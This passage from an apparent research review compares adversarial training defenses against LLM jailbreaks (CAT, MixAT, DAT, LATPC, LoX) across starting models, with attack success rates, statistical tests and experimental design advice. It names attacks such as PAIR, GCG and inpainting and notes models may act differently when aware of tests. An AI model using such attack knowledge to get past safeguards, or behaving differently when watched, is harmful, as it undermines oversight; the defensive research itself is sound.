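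DAT's lead also depends on the inpainting attack. DAT trains on inpainting prompts, although for different requests from those in the test. Without this attack, its worst-case ASR on Llama-3 would be between 8% and 18%, compared with 4% to 10% for MixAT+GCG, so DAT would be slightly ahead at best and might well be behind. On Qwen2.5-14B the two would be nearly tied. The ranking therefore depends on which attacks are included, even though it held when the starting model changed.

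The ranking of CAT and LAT also reversed between two papers that both used Llama-3 as the starting model. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the released LAT model had a worst-case ASR of 94% and CAT had 88%. Dékány and colleagues had earlier measured 40% for the same LAT checkpoint and 82.5% for CAT. Inpainting broke both models on most requests in the newer test, so their worst-case scores could not differ much. Hu and colleagues' modified CAT may also resist PAIR better than the original recipe. PAIR's success rate against the LAT checkpoint was similar in the two papers, at 15% and 20%, but its success rate against CAT was 13% in Hu and colleagues' tests and 70% in Dékány and colleagues'. A change of evaluation and recipe can therefore reverse a ranking, as a change of starting model can.

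Akhondzadeh and colleagues later tested the released DAT models on the same 100 requests. The worst-case ASRs were higher than in the original paper, largely because PAIR's success rate rose from 8% to 38% on Llama-3 and from 0% to 35% on Qwen2.5-14B. DAT was still much more robust than LAT and circuit breakers on Llama-3, as Hu and colleagues had found. ASD beat DAT by 39 points on Llama-3 and 30 on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-14B that lead depends on PAIR, because inpainting succeeded on 11% of requests against both methods and no other attack exceeded 6% against either.

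### Refusal feature methods and regularized CAT

Both comparisons with DAT used only two starting models. Yi and colleagues tested four methods on four starting models. Two of the methods were ReFAT and their own variant of it, LATPC, which also adjusts the model's activations during use to reduce over-refusal. The other two were plain refusal training, which uses no attacks, and a learned safety prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over direct requests and five attacks.

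| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.8 | 23.0 | 48.6 | 72.3 |
| Refusal training | 24.8 | 17.1 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| Learned prompt | 14.6 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 55.2 |
| ReFAT | 18.8 | 12.1 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| LATPC | 5.2 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 21.4 |

LATPC ranks first on every starting model, leading the runner-up by 3.5 to 21.6 points. The order of the other methods depends on the model. For example, ReFAT beats refusal training on Llama-3 and Gemma but loses to it on Qwen2 and Mistral.

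Llama-3 and Gemma also answered the fewest direct harmful requests before training (4.4% and 9.4%, against 13.8% for Qwen2 and 42.1% for Mistral). This would be expected if ReFAT's attack is stronger on models whose refusals are already well developed. With only four models, though, the pattern would have a one-in-six chance of appearing even if ReFAT's advantage were unrelated to how often the models refused before training.

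LATPC's first place is less secure than it appears in the table. On Llama-3, Yi and colleagues also tested LAT, which averaged 5.1%, about the same as LATPC's 5.2%. They did not test LAT on the other three models, so LATPC ranked first there without being compared with its closest competitor.

LATPC's adjustment of activations improves robustness on one model and reduces it on another. Yi and colleagues tested LATPC with and without the adjustment against their strongest attack, which searches for a prompt template that works against the model. The adjustment lowered the attack's success rate from 67.9% to 13.8% on Llama-3 but raised it from 10.7% to 26.4% on Mistral. It reduced over-refusal on both models. A researcher who tested only Llama-3 might therefore conclude that the adjustment improves both safety and usefulness.

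Small differences between methods reverse even more easily. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* proposes ER-CAT, which is CAT plus a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values. Averaged over six attacks, ER-CAT's attack success rate was 6.7 points lower than CAT's on Llama-2-chat and 3.5 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B. It was 3.3 points higher on Vicuna and within a point of CAT's on Mistral, Llama-3.1 and Gemma.

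The paper concludes that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT. The Vicuna results support this, with a win rate 28 points higher for ER-CAT. On Llama-3.1, ER-CAT's win rate was 16 points lower and it was no more robust, so CAT was the better choice. The weight on the adversarial loss also differed, at 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. The paper doesn't include CAT with a weight of 0.1, so ER-CAT's new penalty may not be responsible for the gain on Vicuna.

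### When rankings are stable

The table below lists pairs of methods that one team tested on at least two starting models. The differences are in worst-case ASR for the first six rows and average ASR for the last three.

| First method against second | Starting models | First method's result, in points | Same order on all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixAT against CAT | 6 | 42.5 to 77.5 ahead | Yes |
| DAT against MixAT+GCG | 2 | 41 to 57 ahead | Yes |
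| ASD against DAT | 2 | 30 to 39 ahead | Yes |
| MixAT+GCG against CAT, tested by Hu and colleagues | 2 | 11 to 18 ahead | Yes |
| CAT against LAT | 3 | 30 ahead to 17.5 behind | No |
| CAT against PAP-AT | 6 | 17.5 ahead to 15 behind | No |
| LATPC against ReFAT | 4 | 3.5 to 28 ahead | Yes |
| ReFAT against refusal training | 4 | 6 ahead to 6.4 behind | No |
| ER-CAT against CAT | 6 | 6.7 ahead to 3.3 behind | No |

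In this table, no pair of methods with a lead of more than 30 points on any model changed order on another, while four of the six pairs with smaller leads did. This is partly because a larger lead takes a bigger change to reverse, and partly because a test of 40 requests gives only weak evidence for a lead of 10 or 15 points. Large leads can still reverse, though. CAT led CAPO by 34 points on Mistral-Instruct but lost to it on Llama-2-chat.

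Authorship also matters, because in four of the five stable rows the team that ran the comparison had proposed the winning method. Researchers have the most reason to tune their own method, and a method that wins on every model is easier to publish. Comparisons between two baselines are less affected by these incentives, and most of those in these papers reversed. But the baselines may have been poorly tuned on some models, so the reversals don't prove that the methods work differently on different starting models.

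Results from other teams are therefore especially useful. Hu and colleagues found MixAT+GCG ahead on both of their models, although two of them had worked on CAT and none had worked on MixAT. Zhang and colleagues also found a lower average ASR for MixAT than for CAT (1.25% against 7.5% on Zephyr, and 3.1% against 6.25% on Llama-3). This makes MixAT's lead over CAT the best-supported ranking here, with evidence from three teams and six starting models. The size of that lead is much less certain, because it falls from more than 40 points in the original tests to between 11 and 18 when the attacks include inpainting. The ranking of CAT and LAT lacks comparable support, so someone with a new starting model would have to test both.

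## Choosing starting models for a fair comparison

Most jailbreak studies test one model or a few similar ones, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. A researcher with a small budget must choose between a weakly tuned model such as Zephyr, a strongly tuned one such as Llama-3-Instruct, and a pretrained one such as Mistral-7B. Each choice has a good argument behind it, but each argument has a weak point.

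### The case for a weakly tuned model

A weakly tuned starting model, such as Zephyr or Mistral-Instruct, should show a method's effect most clearly. An improvement is visible only if attacks often succeed before training, and nearly every attack succeeds on these two models. They also refuse very little, so any refusals that appear after training must come from the method.

Most robustness methods train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which is ordinary safety tuning, and then add attacks. A model that has had little safety tuning may gain a lot from the refusals alone, so part of its improvement may not be due to the attacks. In Yi and colleagues' results, plain refusal training achieved 26% of LATPC's reduction in attack success rate on Llama-3, 41% on Gemma, 46% on Qwen2 and 58% on Mistral. Before either kind of training, Llama-3 answered the fewest direct harmful requests,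 followed by Gemma, Qwen2 and Mistral. Four models are few, but the pattern is consistent with a much simpler method being able to provide more of the gain when earlier safety tuning was weaker.

Ordinary safety tuning can work with little data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared a model instruction-tuned without safety examples to versions tuned with 500 and 2,000 of them. Adding the examples reduced harmful answers without hurting general abilities, although too many made the models refuse harmless requests.

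### The case for a strongly tuned model

Developers normally safety-tune a chat assistant before they deploy it, so a robustness method is useful to them only if it adds to what that tuning achieved. Starting from a strongly tuned model tests this directly.

Llama-3-Instruct still had plenty of room for improvement against PAIR attacks in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so the usual objection to starting from such a model, that it leaves little to measure, applies mostly to weak attacks.

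A more serious objection is that outsiders don't know exactly how the developer tuned the model, so they can't tell what the method is building on. For example, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) trains a model to return to a refusal even after the first tokens of a harmful answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already aligned, using 256 harmful requests paired with refusals the model itself had written. Their result is for the method combined with Meta's tuning, and the method might do much worse without that tuning.

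### The case for a pretrained model

A researcher who starts from a pretrained model controls all later tuning and can hold it constant or vary it on purpose. If two results differ, the researcher knows what changed between them.

This control does not cover pretraining, however, and Maini and colleagues found that pretraining can leave differences that tests of refusals miss. Controlling pretraining too is expensive. They filtered 600 billion tokens of text and generated another 100 billion for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

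Research on reasoning has also found that models with the same starting score can respond differently to the same training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two checkpoints of the open model OLMo that each initially solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

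A pretrained model also has to learn how to chat. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a pretrained Qwen maths model much more than its instruction-tuned version. The paper suggests that the pretrained model's starting score was too low because it had never seen the chat template used in training. Part of its gain may therefore have come from learning the format. The same could be true of R2D2, which also started from a pretrained model.

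A researcher who can test only one starting model should probably choose a strongly tuned one and attack it with PAIR, TAP or something stronger. Better attacks can succeed often enough on such a model to leave room for measurable improvement, whereas changing the attack doesn't make Zephyr more like a deployed assistant. A pretrained model is better for studying how earlier tuning changes a method's effect.

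### Designs that separate the causes

The basic remedy for confounding is a factorial design, which applies every method to every starting model. Researchers can then compare methods on the same checkpoint and check whether the differences between methods vary across starting models. Zhang and colleagues did this for CAT with and without WARDEN on four models. Each combination also needs at least two training runs, because otherwise an unlucky run looks the same as a real difference between starting models.

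A factorial design still doesn't show why a method works. For that, the researcher can add ordinary refusal training as a baseline, with the same harmful requests, refusals and number of updates, but no attacks. Let $Y(0,s)$ be the ASR of starting model $s$ without further training, $Y(r,s)$ its ASR after refusal training, and $Y(m,s)$ its ASR after the robustness method. The gain then splits into two parts:

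$$Y(0,s)-Y(m,s)=\underbrace{\big[Y(0,s)-Y(r,s)\big]}_{\text{ordinary safety tuning}}+\underbrace{\big[Y(r,s)-Y(m,s)\big]}_{\text{added by the attacks}}.$$

The label on the second part is accurate only if the method differs from refusal training in nothing but the attacks.

To measure the effect of earlier safety tuning, a researcher can take one pretrained model, give several copies different amounts of safety tuning, and apply each robustness training method to every copy. The copies share their architecture, pretraining and instruction data, so the amount of safety tuning is the only planned difference. Comparing released chat models can't isolate this effect, because they differ in all of these ways at once.

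Finally, each method should get the same tuning effort on each starting model. The researcher should try the same number of settings rather than use identical ones, which can affect two models very differently. If luck alone makes the ASR vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of four runs will be about 5 points lower, on average, than a single run. This is as large as some published differences between methods, so the researcher should retrain with new random seeds after choosing the settings. Hu and colleagues partly equalized effort by giving all the models they trained the same number of parameter updates.

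### A worked example

Suppose a researcher instruction-tunes a 7B pretrained model with 0, 500, 2,000 or 20,000 safety examples in the mix, using two random seeds for each version, which gives eight starting models. The researcher then compares two robustness methods and plain refusal training, trying four settings for each of the three at each level of safety tuning.

| Stage | Calculation | Training runs |
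|---|---|---|
| Creating the starting models | 4 levels × 2 seeds | 8 |
| Choosing settings | 4 settings × 3 kinds of training × 4 levels | 48 |
| Final training | 3 kinds of training × 8 starting models | 24 |
| Total | | 80 |

If a run takes 10 GPU hours, training takes 800 GPU hours. Zhang and colleagues report that their experiments took at least 1,162, so an academic group could do this. Testing would take longer. The full set of attacks in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* took 1,731 seconds per request. At that rate, testing all 32 models, including the eight undefended ones, on 200 requests each would take about 3,100 GPU hours. The researcher could save time by using a faster test to choose the settings and running the full attacks only on the final models.

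These invented results for one method show how to read the outcome:

| Safety examples in earlier tuning | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without further training | 90% | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| ASR after refusal training | 50% | 45% | 38% | 19% |
| ASR after the robustness method | 20% | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Total gain, in points | 70 | 52 | 32 | 15 |
| Part added by the attacks, in points | 30 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

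The total gain falls from 70 points to 15 as earlier tuning increases, but 39 of the 55 lost points come from the part of the gain that refusal training also provides. The attacks removed 60% of what remained after refusal training on the least tuned model and 74% on the most tuned one. Without the refusal-training row, a reader might conclude that the method hardly helps well-tuned models.

### The closest existing studies

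No published study appears to have used this graded design with adversarial training. Tulu 3's released checkpoints could serve as starting models, but Ehghaghi and colleagues did not apply robustness training to them. The checkpoints also come from stages that differ in both the kind and the amount of training.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, came closest. They used DPO to safety-tune pretrained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with different numbers of examples, from 22,500 to 65,600. They then applied a defense that involves no further training. It takes the change in the weights $\Delta W$ that safety tuning produced, keeps the few directions in which the change is largest, and adds more of the same:

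$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{pretrained}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest directions and $\alpha$ sets how much to add. The aim is to make refusals survive later fine-tuning, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on three datasets and measured the ASR on direct harmful requests. Identity shifting is a deliberate attack that gives the model a new persona, while GSM8K and Alpaca are ordinary training data.

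| Pretrained model | Safety examples | GSM8K, without → with LoX | Alpaca | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69.3% → 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84.3% → 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48.3% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 36.6% → 3.3% |

Perin and colleagues conclude that LoX works better on models with more safety tuning. In all six comparisons, the percentage reduction in attack success rate (ASR) from LoX was larger for the model tuned on more safety examples, although the difference was negligible for Mistral on Alpaca. On Llama-2, LoX made identity shifting more successful with 22,500 examples and half as successful with 65,600. Yet all four models had an ASR of zero before the later fine-tuning, so they would have looked equally safe on a test of direct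 refusals.

This is good evidence that the amount of earlier tuning can change or even reverse a defense's effect. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because LoX amplifies existing safety tuning by design and the tests involved no jailbreak prompts. The researchers also used a smaller $\alpha$ for the more heavily tuned Mistral model, which produced nonsense at the usual setting.

### How many starting models a general claim needs

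A sign test gives a rough answer. If two methods were equally good overall, each would have an even chance of winning on any starting model. The probability that one of them wins on all $n$ models is

$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

with the factor of 2 because either method could be the winner. Four wins out of four give $p=0.125$, five out of five 0.063, and six out of six 0.031. At the usual 5% level, a general claim therefore needs at least six starting models without a loss, or nine with one. MixAT's six wins over CAT just pass this test. DAT's two wins over MixAT+GCG give 0.5, however large its leads were.

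The sign test ignores the size of each win. Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. Starting models can take the place of data sets here. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks won by each method. For CAT and PAP-AT on Dékány and colleagues' six models, the worst-case results are:

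| Starting model | Method with the lower ASR | Lead in points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | PAP-AT | 7.5 | 2 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAP-AT | 12.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAP-AT | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 17.5 | 6 |

CAT's ranks add up to 10 and PAP-AT's to 11, the most even split possible with six models. A paper that tested only one of these models could have reported a clear winner.

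For three or more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each starting model and compares their average ranks. Across Zephyr, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, the average ranks are 1 for MixAT, 2.7 for LAT, 3 for PAP-AT and 3.3 for CAT. The test gives $p\approx0.15$, so even a method that ranks first on every model can't produce a significant result when there are so few models and the order of the other methods varies this much between them.

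### Starting models as a sample

To estimate how large a lead one training method will have over another on other models, a researcher can treat the starting models as a sample. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a claim about one checkpoint from a claim about the procedure that produced it. They pretrained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. To compare two treatments, they apply both to each checkpoint. They repeatedly sample checkpoints and test items at random, with replacement, and recalculate the average difference between the treatments. The spread of these averages reflects uncertainty about both the models and the test.

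Six starting models are few for this method, but a simple interval applies the same idea. MixAT's worst-case lead over CAT averages 62.5 points across the six models, with a 95% interval of about 48 to 77. The interval assumes that the models are independent, but these six form three related pairs. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct share a pretrained model, and the other four are two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. CAT beat PAP-AT on both Mistral models and lost to it on both Llama models, as one might expect if related models respond similarly to training.

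If families have $m$ members each and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two members, $n$ models carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, the six models count as four. If members of a family always agreed, they would count as three, and MixAT's unbroken record would give $p=0.25$.

If we average within each model family first, the interval for MixAT's average lead over CAT is about 27 to 98 points. It still excludes zero because the leads are so large. The prediction for a single new family is much less certain, and its 95% interval extends slightly below zero. The evidence that MixAT beats CAT on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that it will do so on any particular new model.

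A large number of models doesn't guarantee a varied sample. The 33 models in Beyer and colleagues' study of faster tests include many versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3, which they chose partly because so many versions existed. Models with the same base can still differ in important ways. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues found that the gap between two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24 points among four models derived from the same Mistral-7B.

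Reasoning research shows the risk of relying on one model family. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes how training with random rewards improved a Qwen2.5 maths model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Mao and colleagues later found large gains from random rewards at some OLMo2 checkpoints and almost none at others, so specifying only the model family may not be precise enough.

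Six unrelated starting models is a reasonable target for a paper that claims one method is generally better. Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 would meet it, though the two Llama generations share a developer. A paper that tests fewer models can still make a useful claim if it names them.

### What existing guidelines cover

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that robustness research tries to measure too much at once. They recommend narrow tests with clear answers, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs or reveal a hidden key. They also recommend open models, standardized evaluations and public leaderboards. A leaderboard would make the tests comparable, but if it ranked finished models without fixing the starting model, the choice of starting model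 would still confound comparisons of training methods.

Beyer and colleagues ask that evaluations use larger sets of requests, documented templates and quantization, equal attack budgets, and several judges backed by manual checks. They want safety and over-refusal reported together. They also suggest that benchmarks include a small fixed set for development and keep the full set for main results, so that researchers stop choosing their own subsets.

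*AdversariaLLM* (2025) implements much of this in software. It provides 12 attacks, 13 judges and corrected chat templates, and requires users to specify a quantization setting. It records the queries, time and computation that each attack uses, and saves the exact tokens sent to the model. The paper also warns that a model trained with one system message may be less robust, and less prone to over-refusal, when tested with another.

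These proposals would remove many of the differences between evaluations, but none of them says which starting models to use or how many. A paper comparing robustness methods should also report:

- the exact starting checkpoint for every method, including baselines, and its pretrained model;
- the system prompt and chat template in both training and testing;
- the starting model's ASR for each attack and its over-refusal rate, measured in the same way as after training;
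- the results of plain refusal training on the same data;
- separate results for every method on every starting model, as well as any average;
- how many settings the researchers tried for each method on each model;
- the number of requests, training runs and attack runs, with intervals;
- how often the judge agreed with a person on replies from the trained models.

For the last item, Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand. *A Coin Flip for Safety* criticizes automated judges based on 6,442 replies with human-verified labels, and it also provides a set of requests whose replies are easier to judge.

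### Carrying the results over to current models

Most of the evidence comes from open models of 7B to 32B parameters released in 2023 and 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and outside researchers usually can't retrain them. The same confound applies to any model, but the ASRs, the margins between methods and perhaps the rankings may differ for these stronger models.

Some findings support applying robustness results from one base model to another. In Howe and colleagues' final results, large and small classifiers benefited proportionally from adversarial training, and the protection also held against a stronger version of the attack used in training. Weaknesses can transfer too, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that GCG suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones. It calls adversarial training the basic defense against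 jailbreaks, but not a sufficient one.

Other differences make transfer less likely. Schwinn and colleagues point out that attackers of deployed systems also have to get past input filters, output classifiers and user monitoring. A method that lowers the model's own ASR by 20 points may add much less protection to a deployed system if the filters already stop the same attacks, or more if it stops attacks that the filters miss. Many attacks also use language models to write their prompts, so they improve as those models improve. Beyer and colleagues note that more capable models may behave differently when they are aware of their situation, in which case a test could underestimate the ASR in ordinary use.

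Results from Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 are probably the least informative about current models, since much of the measured gain may come from safety tuning that current models already have. Results from Llama-3-Instruct and Qwen2.5 under strong attacks are a better guide, but these models are also older. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that research on small open models may quickly become obsolete. They reply that open models keep getting more capable, and that making even a 7B model robust was still an unsolved problem when they wrote in 2025. Applying CAT, MixAT and plain refusal training to several recent open models from different developers would be an inexpensive test of the objection. If MixAT's lead of more than 40 points disappeared on those models, the smaller leads in the older results would deserve little trust.
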